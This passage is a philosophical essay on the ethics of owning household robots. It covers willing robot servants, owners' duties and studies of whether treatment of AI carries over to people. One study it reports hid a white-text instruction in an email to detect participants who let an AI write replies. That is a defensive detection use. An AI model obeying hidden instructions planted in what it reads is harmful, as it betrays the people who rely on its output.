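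A critic can deny that consciousness would survive all these operations. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that even well-known sceptics such as John Searle have only doubted that machines built in particular ways could be conscious. This answer is enough to support their conclusion that such beings are possible, but it does not establish whether any particular robot on sale is one of them.

Bryson wanted makers to back up robots' memories so that nobody would hesitate to sacrifice a robot in a fire. Schwitzgebel and Garza also discuss whether a being with backup copies has less to lose. They grant that if one being splits into five nearly identical ones, the death of one ten minutes later seems less tragic than the death of someone unique. But engineers could also build machines as fragile and irreplaceable as we are. Even a perfect backup would not stop a robot from feeling pain, so backing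 up its memories would not entitle anyone to hurt it.

### Servants who want to serve

Makers might try to avoid the problem by building robots that love their work. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended this idea since 2007, and Navon takes the contrast between slaves and willing servants in *The Virtuous Servant Owner* from Petersen. If a robot delights in folding laundry, nobody has to force it, and both the robot and its owner seem to benefit. Petersen gives little weight to the feeling that this must be wrong, because such gut reactions have been unreliable in the past.

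Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that it would be wrong, other things being equal, to create artificial servants who are willing to serve. He describes them as favourably as he can. They are about as intelligent as we are, they enjoy serving, and they never have to do anything immoral. They may leave whenever they like, although they never want to. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence, so nobody has brainwashed them out of earlier desires. But they want nothing unrelated to their service, and Bales thinks that creating them like this impairs their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves.

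He draws on Thomas Hill's example of a wife who is utterly devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants to entertain. She does this willingly but does not seem to have much of a life of her own. A robot that wanted only what its owner wanted would have even less of one, because the wife presumably has some independent desires.

This comparison does not fit every willing servant. A robot might love vacuuming for its own sake, without caring whether anyone wants a clean carpet. Bales objects to this robot because of where its desire came from. He cites a story by Alfred Mele about two graduate students, the industrious Ann and the easy-going Beth. Their dean hypnotises Beth to make her as industrious as Ann. The two women now have similar desires, but only Beth's autonomy seems impaired, so it matters how a person came to have her desires.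 The robot's maker gave it a love of vacuuming to suit customers.

Bales objects to making someone as a tool for somebody else. He does not object to every desire that has an outside cause, since human desires have outside causes too. He doubts that his own autonomy would suffer even if a god had designed him. A creator can choose a being's goals for that being's good and leave it free to decide how to pursue them.

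The story about Beth supports only part of this. The dean overrode goals that she already had, whereas a new robot has no earlier goals to override. The story shows that a person's history can matter, but not that the robot's history is bad. That conclusion depends on the judgement that being created as a tool makes a being less free. Many people would condemn parents who genetically engineered a daughter to adore cleaning so that they could save money on a cleaner. But they might condemn the parents without thinking that the daughter, once grown up and happily cleaning, was unfree.

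Bartek Chomanski's 2019 objection fits this second reaction. He concedes that willing servants could be fully autonomous on some accounts of autonomy, but he thinks their makers would still show something like the vice of manipulativeness. His objection also helps with a difficulty for Bales. A robot that loves serving can hardly complain that its makers should have given it other desires, because they might then have made a different robot. On Chomanski's account, the makers can act badly even if the robot has nothing to complain about.

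However, Chomanski criticises the people who design such robots, while most masters would only buy them. Buyers don't manipulate anyone's desires themselves, but they pay a company to do it and give it a reason to do it again.

### What a master would owe the robot

Bales sets aside how people should treat willing servants that already exist. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that the makers of humanlike minds would probably owe them more than they owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children. They quote the creature in *Frankenstein*, who claims justice and even affection from his maker. A customer did not make the robot, but he has taken control of a being that can be hurt, and this would give him duties to the robot itself.

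These duties would depend on what the robot's mind was like. If it could feel pain but not think about its life, it would have claims like a dog's. Its owner should not hurt it for fun or leave it in distress out of laziness. Some of the rules Navon left out when he adapted Maimonides would become relevant again. An owner who sat down to dinner before seeing to a robot in pain would be neglecting it, and a heavy workload could be cruel.

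A robot with a humanlike mind would have stronger claims on its owner. He should listen to its complaints because they might be justified, not only because listening is good for him. He should not sell it, and he should let it refuse his orders or leave if it wanted to, so he could be at most its employer.

Willing servants complicate this view. A robot that only wanted to serve would never use its freedom to leave, and its owner might make it miserable by dismissing it on principle. If he paid engineers to give it more independent desires, he would be doing to it roughly what the dean did to Beth. Perhaps he should let it keep serving and give it chances to develop other interests. The case against willing servants is therefore mainly a case against making them, since refusing to be the master of one that already exists could be unkind.

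### What to do while robot minds are uncertain

It may be very difficult to tell when a robot has interests. In *The Rights of Machines*, Gunkel gives the example of Simroid, a robot for training dentists that cries out when a student hurts it. Few people would be persuaded by this alone that Simroid feels pain, though crying out is one of the signs they use to judge that a person is in pain. Gunkel adds that it might be wrong to settle the question by building a robot that could suffer, because the experiment could succeed only if the robot suffered.

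Nobody can be certain about any other mind, but we have far better evidence about our neighbours than about Simroid. A neighbour has a brain like ours, and nobody designed his cry of pain. Engineers gave Simroid its cry to help teach dentistry, and that purpose is enough to explain it. We should be more uncertain about whether a machine has feelings when it behaves in ways that its makers did not plan and cannot explain without mentioning feelings.

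Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that makers avoid building machines whose moral status is unclear. They also want machines designed so that people's reactions to them match their moral status. For example, a robot that feels nothing should not beg for its life, and one that can suffer should not look like a vacuum cleaner. Bryson would agree about the begging, but her rule would not permit a robot that mattered morally. Schwitzgebel and Garza's rule would permit one if its status were clear and people treated it accordingly.

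The uncertainty requires much less of owners at present. The owner of a robot that fetches slippers does not need to give up his sleep or savings for its sake. He might still refrain from acts that he can easily avoid and that would be dreadful if he were wrong about the robot, such as smashing it for entertainment while it screams.

### How the two arguments come apart

A person who owns a mindless robot may still lose skills, as Coeckelbergh fears, or grow fond of being obeyed, as Miller fears. But he does not wrong the robot, and the debate about willing servants does not apply to him. Conversely, a modest woman who cooks her own meals and never raises her voice might own a robot with a humanlike mind. Being its master has not harmed her, but she would wrong the robot by keeping it as her property.

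The two arguments also call for different remedies. A man who finds that a mindless robot is making him domineering can throw it away, but if the robot has interests, that could be worse than anything he has done to it so far. Programmed refusals like those Navon recommends might be enough to protect the character of a mindless robot's owner, but a robot with interests would need to be able to refuse for its own reasons.

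A person could get recognition worth having only from a robot that was free to think badly of him and leave, and he would not be that robot's master. If engineers one day gave his robot a mind but also made it want to serve him, they would have built in its admiration too, and he would have little more reason to be proud of that admiration than he has now.

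## Does ordering robots about change how people treat each other?

A person who owns a mindless robot cannot wrong it, but he can wrong his wife or his staff if living with the robot makes him treat them worse. Much of the case for a master's responsibilities depends on the claim that his behaviour will carry over in this way, which covers three predictions. He may become ruder because he loses the habit of saying "please". He may come to expect people to serve him and resent it when they refuse. Or he may become crueller because he has got used to ignoring signs of distress. One of these could happen without the others. For example, a polite man may still expect his wife to do all the cooking.

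The predictions also need different evidence. Researchers can detect rudeness by listening to how people talk. People show entitlement mostly when someone refuses them, so a study of it has to include a refusal. Cruelty is harder to study because few people are cruel while a researcher is watching, and hardly anyone admits to it in a questionnaire.

The recent experiments mostly involve chatbots, which are much cheaper to hand out than robots. Giving orders to a chatbot also differs from befriending or abusing it, so we may learn little about one of these from studying another.

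### Rudeness

Most people are already blunt when they give machines orders. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts 250,000 conversations with AI by the user's tone. In 81.5% of them the user was blunt, giving terse commands or bare requests and never acknowledging what the AI had produced. The user was neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, and deferential in 0.4%, for example apologising for having to ask. In only 0.9% was the user rude, meaning dismissive, condescending or hostile.

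Being blunt with a machine is a minor vice at most. People also type bare phrases into search engines, and "please" adds nothing to a request for a spreadsheet formula. If this habit carried over to how people treat each other, it would most likely make them curt rather than abusive.

In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024), Tey, Mazar and colleagues tested whether working briefly with a chatbot changes how people judge a stranger. They recruited 500 people for one experiment and 761 for another. Each participant spent two and a half minutes with a partner, thinking up a funny caption for a photograph. Some believed that their partner was an AI, and others that it was a person called Alex. Everyone actually worked with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted to write more like a human when it played Alex. The participants then rated, out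 of ten, a caption supposedly written by another person, called Taylor.

People who thought they were working with an AI were more demanding and less warm, treated their partner more like a tool, and left more of the writing to it. But they were no less polite. Afterwards they gave Taylor lower marks, by 0.24 of a standard deviation in the first experiment, so the average person who had worked with the "AI" marked Taylor lower than about 59% of those who had worked with "Alex".

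In the second experiment, participants gave Taylor two marks, one that Taylor would see and one that only the researchers would see. The "AI" group was harsher in both, by 0.24 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively. They seem to have thought less of Taylor's work, since a loss of tact alone should have lowered only the mark that Taylor would see.

The experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about masters. Tey and colleagues told people at random whether their partner was an AI, but they did not tell anyone to be demanding, so the demanding tone may not have caused the low marks. They also had no group that worked alone, so perhaps a few pleasant minutes with Alex made people generous and working with an AI had no effect. The researchers measured the effect straight away and do not know how long it lasts. They suggest that a "cool down" period might help before somebody moves from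 using an AI to judging a person's work. That would be good advice for a manager, but hardly needed if the effect fades within minutes.

In July 2025, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (*How Human is AI?*, 2026) recruited American employees who supervised other people and had them work with ChatGPT on a statement about a dangerous toy and then on an ethical dilemma. They told some participants to praise ChatGPT, some to express anger at it, some to blame it and make it feel ashamed, and the rest to stay neutral. Each participant then had five minutes to answer an email from Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who admitted to forgetting an important product test. To catch people who let an AI write the reply, the researchers hid an instruction in white type to use the word "oblivious". They excluded the 19 replies that contained it.

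Among the 151 remaining emails, those from people who had blamed ChatGPT were more hostile than those from people who had praised it, with average hostility scores of 2.08 and 1.21. They also expressed more disappointment in Jamie. Writing these emails is closer to a master's behaviour than marking a joke is, because Jamie is a subordinate who has made a mistake.

However, Bernays and colleagues report a difference between blame and praise, which may show that blaming a machine makes people harsher, that praising one makes them gentler, or a little of both. The groups averaged fewer than 40 people. Since the researchers had told people to shame ChatGPT, some may have assumed they were also meant to reply sternly to Jamie.

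In their other results, independent raters thought ChatGPT's answers improved more when people praised it than when they stayed neutral. Anger had the same effect, to a smaller extent. If shouting at a machine gets better work out of it, its owner has a reason to shout again. He could learn bad manners this way even from a robot that never flattered anyone. It is less clear that he would expect shouting to work on Jamie.

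#### Children and the word "bungo"

Parents worry most about children, who are still learning how to ask for things. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) invented a word to see whether children who learned it from a machine would use it with a person. They had 22 children aged five to ten chat with an animated character on a tablet. A researcher elsewhere secretly spoke the character's lines into a second device, and software turned them into a synthetic voice. The character told each child that it sometimes spoke too slowly, and that saying "bungo" would make it speed up.

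Other speakers then slowed their speech without mentioning the word. Of the 22 children, 17 said "bungo" to a second character and 15 said it to their own parent. Only four said it to a researcher they hadn't met before, with whom they were more likely to follow the usual rule of not interrupting a stranger. When the study continued at home, 11 of the 20 parents who tried speaking slowly reported that their children still used the word, according to the University of Washington (2021).

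"Bungo" is a small order, so the children did use a machine command with their families. But they said it to their parents with a warmth they had not shown the character, and several families treated it as an inside joke. Some children disliked it and told their parents to stop acting like robots. Alexis Hiniker, who led the study, concluded that children have a deep sense that robots are not people and do not want anyone to blur that distinction.

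Hiniker and colleagues tested a small group of children in a single session, using a harmless nonsense word, and did not compare them with children who had learned the word from a person. A child who has shouted at a speaker every morning for three years may behave differently. Still, the result fits what linguists already knew. Even two-year-olds explain themselves differently to a parent and to an unfamiliar adult, and people of all ages soften their requests more for high-status listeners than for low-status ones. A child who can adjust her speech in this way can probably be curt to a machine and still be polite to a headteacher.

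The comparison is less reassuring for people of low status. A child who learns from a robot how to speak to something that serves her might speak that way to a cleaner or a waiter, but not to strangers or her parents. The study could not detect this because none of the people in it served the children. It also could not detect a change in the parents, who may have spent years giving orders to the same machines.

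### Entitlement and withdrawal

Cappuccio and colleagues fear that a robot's deference will lead its owner to expect deference from everyone. To test this, researchers would have to vary how deferential the robot is and watch how its users react when a person refuses them something. None of the experiments described here does either. The best recent trial concerns companions rather than servants, and it measures what people think of their relationships.

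Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, offer a theory of when people's treatment of AI should carry over to their treatment of each other. They argue that someone who sees an AI as conscious deals with it using the mental patterns he has learned for dealing with people, and that practising those patterns on the AI may change how he uses them with people. This applies whether or not the AI is conscious. The theory is welcome for Bryson's position, since an owner who thinks of his robot as a machine should be fairly safe from this effect.

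In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. They asked participants for time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 people finished.

Chatting with Replika made no significant difference to people's loneliness or to their satisfaction with their friends, family and community. The Replika users and the comparison group also did not differ in how helpful or harmful they thought their daily task had been for their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had gone by day 21.

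People who attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika also reported a greater, mostly positive effect on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano regard this as support for their theory, but it is not strong support, because they did not assign anyone to see Replika as humanlike. People who enjoyed Replika may have both attributed a mind to it and said it improved their social lives. The same people scored no better or worse on the longer questionnaire about friends and family. Even among those who played word games, people who saw something like a mind in the game tended to report a greater effect on their relationships.

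The trial found no overall effect, which is somewhat reassuring, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. If Replika's effect were as small as the one on Taylor's marks, the trial would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

It also relied on people to assess themselves, which is a poor way to detect entitlement. A man who has started to expect his wife to wait on him may sincerely report that his marriage is better than ever, so it would be more useful to ask his wife.

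Some results suggest that the process Cappuccio and colleagues describe may often stop early because people get bored, and someone who is bored with a robot probably does not care whether it admires him. In a study that Guingrich and Graziano review, Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. The participants liked it less and told it less about themselves as time went on, and at the end they did not regard it as a friend. Four weeks after the Replika trial, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% of the people who had played word games. But researchers had asked these people to use a chatbot. Someone who buys a robot companion presumably wants one and may not tire of it so quickly.

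The same literature is relevant to the widow who stops ringing her sister. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants reported socialising slightly less by the end, and those who talked to it for longer tended to be lonelier. The effects were very small, though, and the study had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether people would have socialised less that month anyway.

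Chandra and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind in a five-week study of 149 people. They encouraged some to discuss personal matters with a chatbot every day and told the others to use AI as they normally would. The people who confided in a chatbot became more attached to it, but they also came to like spending time with other people more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, calls for rigorous study of whether AI companions replace human company. It notes that neither a four-week trial nor a twelve-month survey, which it considers the strongest evidence for that worry, had a comparison group without AI. Navon and Bryson may be right about the widow, but no experiment with people like her has yet shown it.

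### Cruelty and indifference

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) gives the most troubling evidence, although its participants did not order a robot to do anything. In one experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or running and jumping over obstacles. They then read about three ways a company might treat its workers: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse workers wear wristbands that tracked their every movement. People who had seen the robot dance supported these plans more, averaging 3.04 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.64 among those who saw the other video.

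Kim and McGill explain this by how people judge a category. Someone who has just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trusts politicians in general less, because they now include that politician in their idea of what politicians are like. Similarly, a dancing robot seems to have more of a mind than a jumping one, so people place it closer to humans. But it still seems to have much less of a mind than a person, so people who include it in their idea of humanity think less of humans in general.

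A second experiment, with 451 people, tested this explanation by making the robot less like a person. Some participants read that Atlas also had infrared and X-ray vision. Among them the result reversed, and those who had seen it dance rated human beings as more human than the others did. The explanation predicts this reversal, since X-ray vision sets the robot apart from people. In a third experiment, with 651 people, reading about an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions slightly lowered people's view of humanity, but reading about an AI that made brilliant medical diagnoses did not. The harm therefore seems to come from a machine's apparent feelings rather than its intelligence.

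The researchers also gave participants a real choice between gift cards from Amazon and Costco, to be awarded if they won a prize draw. Before choosing, participants read an article about AI and then one about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses. About 65% of those who had read that AI was emotionally gifted chose Amazon, compared with 52% of those who had read that it was emotionally limited.

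This last comparison is unclear because the article about AI's limits told readers that machines lack human empathy and intuition, which may have reminded them of what is valuable about people, including warehouse workers. In that case, this article made readers kinder and the other had no effect. The third experiment is more convincing because its comparison group read about a dull survey program, but its effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

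If Kim and McGill are right, their findings give some experimental support to Bryson's claim that humanising robots dehumanises people. They give less support to Cappuccio and colleagues, because they suggest that a humanlike robot can do harm without obeying or flattering anyone. Saying "please" to the robot would not remove this danger. The findings would also support Navon's advice to keep remembering that the robot is a machine.

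Participants in the first experiment also reported how much power and control they wanted. Those who had watched the dancing robot did not want significantly more than the others. This is slight evidence against the idea that humanlike robots make people want more power, but watching a video is very different from having a robot serve you.

Supporting a bad canteen in a survey is callous rather than cruel. Nobody in these experiments hit a robot, ignored its cries or made it beg, so none of them tests the fear, which goes back to Kant's remarks about animals, that a person can harden himself by ignoring signs of pain. Bernays and colleagues came closest by having people try to shame a chatbot, but participants only had to follow instructions for a few minutes. People who abuse machines because they enjoy it may already be different from others, so their later conduct would not show what the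 abuse had done to them.

### The comparison with violent games

People have had a similar argument for decades about violent films and video games. Neither a player who shoots a character on a screen nor an owner who kicks his robot harms anybody, but critics say that each is practising something he may later do to a real person. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, calls the robot version the "cruel habits" argument. He thinks both versions depend on the factual claim that how we treat a representation of something affects how we treat the thing itself.

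When Sparrow wrote, researchers still disagreed about the effects of games. He describes two camps that scorn each other. In the first, many social psychologists and some feminists think it obvious that violent or sexist media make people more violent or sexist. In the second, many scholars of games and culture see little or no evidence of this, and emphasise that violent media have not visibly affected national rates of violent crime. He thinks an argument about robots that relies on the first camp's claim will convince only people who already believe it, and will repeat a familiar debate. He therefore looks for a reason to criticise cruelty to robots that does not depend on how it affects a person's later behaviour.

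This is a sensible debating tactic, but a divided audience does not make the question unanswerable. The camps he describes are partly looking at different things. If games made players slightly more irritable, a psychologist might notice it in a laboratory, but it would not appear in the murder figures. Similarly, barking at robots could make a family a good deal less happy without leading anyone to commit a crime.

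Sparrow also points out that robotics researchers cannot easily dismiss the causal claim, because they depend on it themselves. A robot can teach a child arithmetic or good manners only if what she does with the robot affects what she does elsewhere. People who say that violent fantasies with robots make real violence less likely also assume that robots affect behaviour. And companies would not pay for advertising if representations never influenced what people do. Some carry-over is therefore likely, but this does not show that rudeness to a robot carries over, since a child can learn arithmetic from a robot and still know that her teacher is a person.

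A robot could be more of a danger than a game in some ways and less of one in others. A man playing a soldier in a game is pretending, but a man who tells his robot to bring him a coffee is speaking as himself and really wants the coffee, and he might say the same words to his daughter. Some robotics researchers also think a robot's body lets it influence people's behaviour more than a screen can. But games reward players for violence, while most household robots give their owners no particular reason to be violent. An owner who only asks for coffee is practising something that is acceptable between people if he asks nicely.

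A body might also help people distinguish machines from human beings. A message to a chatbot looks just like a message to a colleague, and people may type both on the same keyboard within a minute of each other, but a robot with wheels and a plastic face looks nothing like a colleague. So the results about captions and emails could overestimate how much a household robot would change the way its owner treats other people, or underestimate it if the body matters as much as those researchers think.

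### Whether robots could make people kinder

If bad habits carry over from machines to people, good ones might too. Sparrow notes that some plans to use robots in education assume a child who has looked after a robot pet will look after a real one better. He doubts that kindness to a robot is real kindness, but he leaves open the possibility that a person could become kind by practising on one.

There is some evidence that robots and chatbots can make people more sociable. Hiniker and colleagues cite an experiment in which autistic children who interacted with a social robot then spoke and interacted more with other people than children in a comparison group. In another experiment they cite, autistic people who practised social skills with a conversational program became more skilful. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which an AI companion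 made students less lonely and more attached to their university than students who received nothing. It also cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers said they used AI companions to practise social interactions.

These results are encouraging for shy children and lonely students, but a sociable person can still be unkind, for example to waiters. The students' comparison group did nothing, so the benefit might have come from having a pleasant daily activity rather than from the AI. The robots in these studies also helped people rather than receiving care from them, and a robot that teaches conversation is more like a tutor than a pet or a servant.

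The emails to Jamie may be the best evidence that kindness to a machine carries over to people. The supervisors who had told ChatGPT to be proud of its work wrote friendlier replies. If praising the machine made them gentler, Navon would have an argument for courtesy that does not depend on Maimonides. To show that it did, researchers would have to find that these supervisors were also friendlier than those who had stayed neutral.

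Abbo and colleagues found, in the research on social robots, both the hope that a robot might help people connect with one another and the fear that it might reduce their contact. A robot could easily do both in the same household. For example, a grandmother might call her grandson to tell him what her robot had said, and then spend the evening with the robot instead of her bridge club.

### A trial that could settle the matter

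A decisive trial would have to put robots in people's homes, vary how the robots behave, and measure how their owners treat other people. The participants should be adults who want a household robot and live with at least one other person. Researchers would randomly assign each household to one of four conditions for a year.

Some households in the trial would get a deferential robot that would fetch things, give reminders, admire its owner, call him "sir" if he liked that, and stay cheerful when he insulted it. Others would get a plain robot, the same machine doing the same jobs just as promptly but without praise or displays of loyalty. A third group would get a faceless machine that did the same chores at the push of a button and never spoke. The rest would go on a waiting list and get a robot after the trial.

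Comparing the deferential robot with the plain one would show the effect of deference. Comparing the plain robot with the faceless machine would show whether it matters that people are ordering something humanlike. If owners of the faceless machine began treating others worse than people on the waiting list did, the cause would probably be having the work done for them, which is closer to what worried Jefferson and Coeckelbergh.

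Researchers would need about 400 households in each of the four conditions, or 1,600 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 of a standard deviation between two conditions. That is roughly the size of the effect on Taylor's marks. To detect a difference half as large, they would need nearly 1,600 households in each condition. Before starting, they should decide how large a difference would justify asking owners to change their behaviour. Otherwise each side could choose a threshold afterwards that suits its own view.

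A year would give the novelty time to wear off and any habits time to form. The researchers should test people before the robots arrive, after six months, at the end of the year, and again three months after taking the robots away. A man who is rude only while he has the robot may just be carrying over the way he talks to it, as people do when they come home from work and talk to their families like colleagues. If he is still ruder than he was at the start after three months without the robot, he has changed more deeply.

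To measure rudeness, researchers would ask participants at the start to agree to being observed in everyday situations without being told when. Each participant would then have to call a helpline to sort out a small problem. Raters would score recordings of the calls for rudeness without knowing which machine each caller had at home.

**Entitlement.** Each participant would do a paid task with an assistant, really an actor, who would politely refuse to do an unreasonable share of the boring part. Researchers would record whether the participant accepted this, argued or complained, and how he then divided the money with the assistant. Comparing participants with the waiting list would be especially useful here, because many people who have never owned a robot also dislike being refused.

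To measure cruelty, researchers could let participants decide how much of a stranger's bonus to take away for a trivial mistake. This is very mild cruelty, but a real person loses money, and researchers could compensate them later.

Relatives could also report on the participants, but they would know what kind of robot was in the house and might blame it for a bad temper the participant already had. Colleagues would be better judges in this respect.

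The household trial would probably include very few people who abuse their robots. If owners were hostile as rarely as users were in the 250,000 conversations, about four in 400 would be hostile. Researchers would therefore have to study abuse in a separate, shorter experiment with adults. They could ask some to hit a robot that whimpers, some to hit the same robot while it stays silent, and some to hit a punchbag, then give everyone the same choice about a stranger's bonus. If only the people who heard the whimpering became harsher, the cause would be ignoring the signs of pain. If all three groups became harsher, the hitting itself would be a likelier cause, and a group that hit nothing could confirm it.

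Researchers should not assign children to hurt a robot, but they could assign them to look after one. Some children would receive a robot dog that needed feeding and comforting, others the same robot dog without any needs, and others a soft toy. After several months, observers who did not know what each child had received could watch how gently the child handled a real rabbit and how readily the child helped a younger one who was upset.

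If owners of deferential robots treated the assistant worse than owners of plain ones did, Cappuccio and colleagues would be right about what deference does to people, and it would make sense to ask manufacturers for robots with a plainer manner. If people with either kind of robot treated the assistant worse than people with the faceless machine did, changing the robot's manners would not be enough. If the differences were all clearly smaller than the threshold the researchers had set in advance, a master who was rude to his robot could fairly say that his rudeness harmed nobody else.

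## Can cruelty or kindness to a robot show a person's character?

The way a master treats his robot may show that he has a bad character, even if he never harms anybody. Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot can show a person's character, but he does not argue the same for kindness. Coeckelbergh doubts that Sparrow can treat the two so differently.

### Sparrow's cases of cruelty

Sparrow starts with a video that the robotics company Boston Dynamics released in February 2015. In it, a man kicks a four-legged robot called Spot hard in the side to show that it can recover its balance. Many viewers commented that they felt sorry for Spot or that the kick was cruel, although Spot feels nothing.

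Not everyone shares this reaction, so Sparrow adds some imaginary cases. In one, a robot dog looks much more like a real dog and flinches, cowers and cries out. A man beats it, gets more and more enraged, and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. Sparrow finds it hard not to think this is morally reprehensible, even if the man owns the robot and bought it for this purpose.

In another case, a man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He is always polite and gentle with the white robot, but he orders the black one around, swears at it and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people will call this racist and wrong. He also imagines someone who builds a robot that looks like a former partner and sexually assaults it. He thinks this would be wrong even if the former partner never found out.

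Sparrow explains these judgements by saying that virtues and vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies. Only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so the enjoyment is enough to make the act vicious, whatever the person does afterwards.

On this explanation, the man's attitude matters more than the blow. Someone who kicks a vending machine because he lost a coin in it is bad-tempered rather than cruel, and a man who curtly tells his robot to bring the coffee reveals even less about himself. In the case of the two butlers, the man's politeness to the white robot is part of the evidence that he is racist, because we would have no reason to call him racist if he beat both robots. Courtesy to a robot can therefore reveal something about a person, in this case something bad.

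The man with the baseball bat might reply that he enjoys only the performance and would be horrified to see anyone hurt a real dog. If this is true, he seems to lack the disposition that makes people cruel to dogs. Sparrow would still criticise him, because Sparrow holds that it is unethical to enjoy representations of unethical behaviour. He says someone who enjoys poring over accounts of rape and murder in true-crime books may be vicious too.

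This seems too broad, since a reader may enjoy a crime story for its puzzle or because she wants the police to catch the murderer. It is more plausible if she enjoys the victim's suffering. A man who buys a robot dog to hear it whimper has no puzzle to solve, and it is hard to say what he enjoys apart from the signs of pain. But that judgement doesn't extend to everyone who has hit a robot.

### How onlookers judge people who abuse robots

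People seem to judge a person's character when they see that person abuse a robot. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs of a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid.

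The viewers reported more anger about the abuse of the two-legged robot (average 4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than about that of the spider robot (3.04). In their written comments, viewers of the spider often discussed its technical abilities or the damage to property, and some called their own pity irrational. More viewers condemned the abuser's character as the robots became more humanlike.

The people in the videos did different things to each robot, so the robots' looks may not fully explain the viewers' judgments of character. Those judgments could also be wrong, since someone who sees only a kick may condemn an engineer for doing his job.

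Not everybody thinks about character when they see a robot abused. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on 201 people who watched abuse of the same three kinds of robot and whose moral foundations, the basic concerns behind people's moral judgements, were also measured. People who scored low on progressivism tended to judge the abuser's character, while those who scored high tended to think about the future. So the expressive claim may come naturally to some people, while others want to know what the abuse will lead to.

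Researchers could test whether cruelty to a robot reveals a person's character without showing that the habit carries over to people. They could find out which people enjoy hurting a lifelike robot, then ask colleagues who know nothing about the robot how those people treat others. If the people who enjoyed it were no crueller than anyone else, cruelty to robots would be poor evidence of how someone treats people. Sparrow could still say that taking pleasure in the robot's cries is a vice in itself, even in someone who is gentle with every person and animal.

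### Why kindness to a robot might not be a virtue

Sparrow next imagines an owner who is always nice to her robot dog. She remembers to pat it every day, takes it for "walks", cuddles it, gives it "treats" and speaks to it kindly. He finds nothing admirable in this. He thinks that even if practising on the robot made her kind, what she does to it would not itself be kindness.

His first reason is that virtue is easier to fake than vice. Aristotle observed that there are more ways to go wrong than to go right, and Sparrow infers that an apparent virtue is more likely to be false than an apparent vice. Mistaking vice for virtue also does more damage than the reverse, because a bad person whom nobody criticises may go on hurting people, while a good person will probably stay good without praise. We are therefore right to be more suspicious of apparent virtue.

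Sparrow thinks this suspicion affects how we judge failed attempts. We think attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, even if the attempt is hopelessly clumsy. But we don't think trying to help someone is nearly as good as helping them, and if the attempt is incompetent enough, we begin to doubt the motive. If a man tries to save a drowning swimmer by reading to him from a first-aid manual, we may wonder whether he really wanted to save the swimmer. Cruelty to a robot never hurts it and kindness never benefits it, but we discount the kindness more for failing.

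The comparison with attempted murder is weaker than it looks. An attempted murderer believes that his victim can die, whereas the man with the baseball bat knows that his robot dog cannot feel pain. He is more like someone who knowingly stabs a dummy of his enemy, which may be hateful but is not attempted murder. The owner who pats her robot dog may likewise know that she is not making it happy, in which case she is not trying to.

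Sparrow can still say that it is bad to enjoy the appearance of cruelty, whereas enjoying the appearance of kindness is nothing special. This is plausible because kindness to real people is often inconvenient. For example, a neighbour may need a lift to hospital at three in the morning. The owner of a robot dog can enjoy feeling kind by patting it whenever she likes, without ever being inconvenienced.

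Sparrow wants to say that kindness to a robot is not virtuous at all. He admits that this first reason does not fully support that claim, because such kindness could still be some evidence of a kind disposition.

### Practical wisdom about what is real

Sparrow's second reason is that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works. Kindness aims to improve the lives of people and other sentient creatures. A wise person knows that a robot has no welfare to improve, so she would not direct her kindness at it. He thinks vice has no such requirement. A cruel person who misunderstands the world is still cruel, though he may be less successful at it.

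Sparrow allows that some reactions to robots are virtuous. If a woman winces when she sees someone kick a robot dog, she may be reacting out of concern for real dogs. He does not think patting the robot could express affection for dogs in the same way, because she would be substituting a representation for real dogs. He also allows that someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog might show real kindness to it. But this would seldom apply to the robot's master, who presumably knows it is a robot.

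The example of a widow kissing a photograph of her husband challenges part of this argument. She knows that the photograph feels nothing, but the kiss expresses real love. Someone whose robot dog copied the looks and habits of a dead pet might pat it in the same spirit. Sparrow could answer that the widow shows love for her husband but does him no kindness, since the kiss doesn't help him. This would defend his claim about kindness, but it also suggests that the claim doesn't cover every virtue. Patience, for example, is partly about controlling one's anger, which an owner can do whether or not anyone benefits.

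Miyahara and Shimizu make a similar argument about chatbots in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*. They begin with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and deserved moral treatment. He pointed out that it talked about its feelings and said it wanted Google to consider its well-being. Aristotle thought that each virtue lies between too much and too little. A compassionate person listens to such requests from a colleague, but Miyahara and Shimizu say that listening to a chatbot in the same way takes compassion too far.

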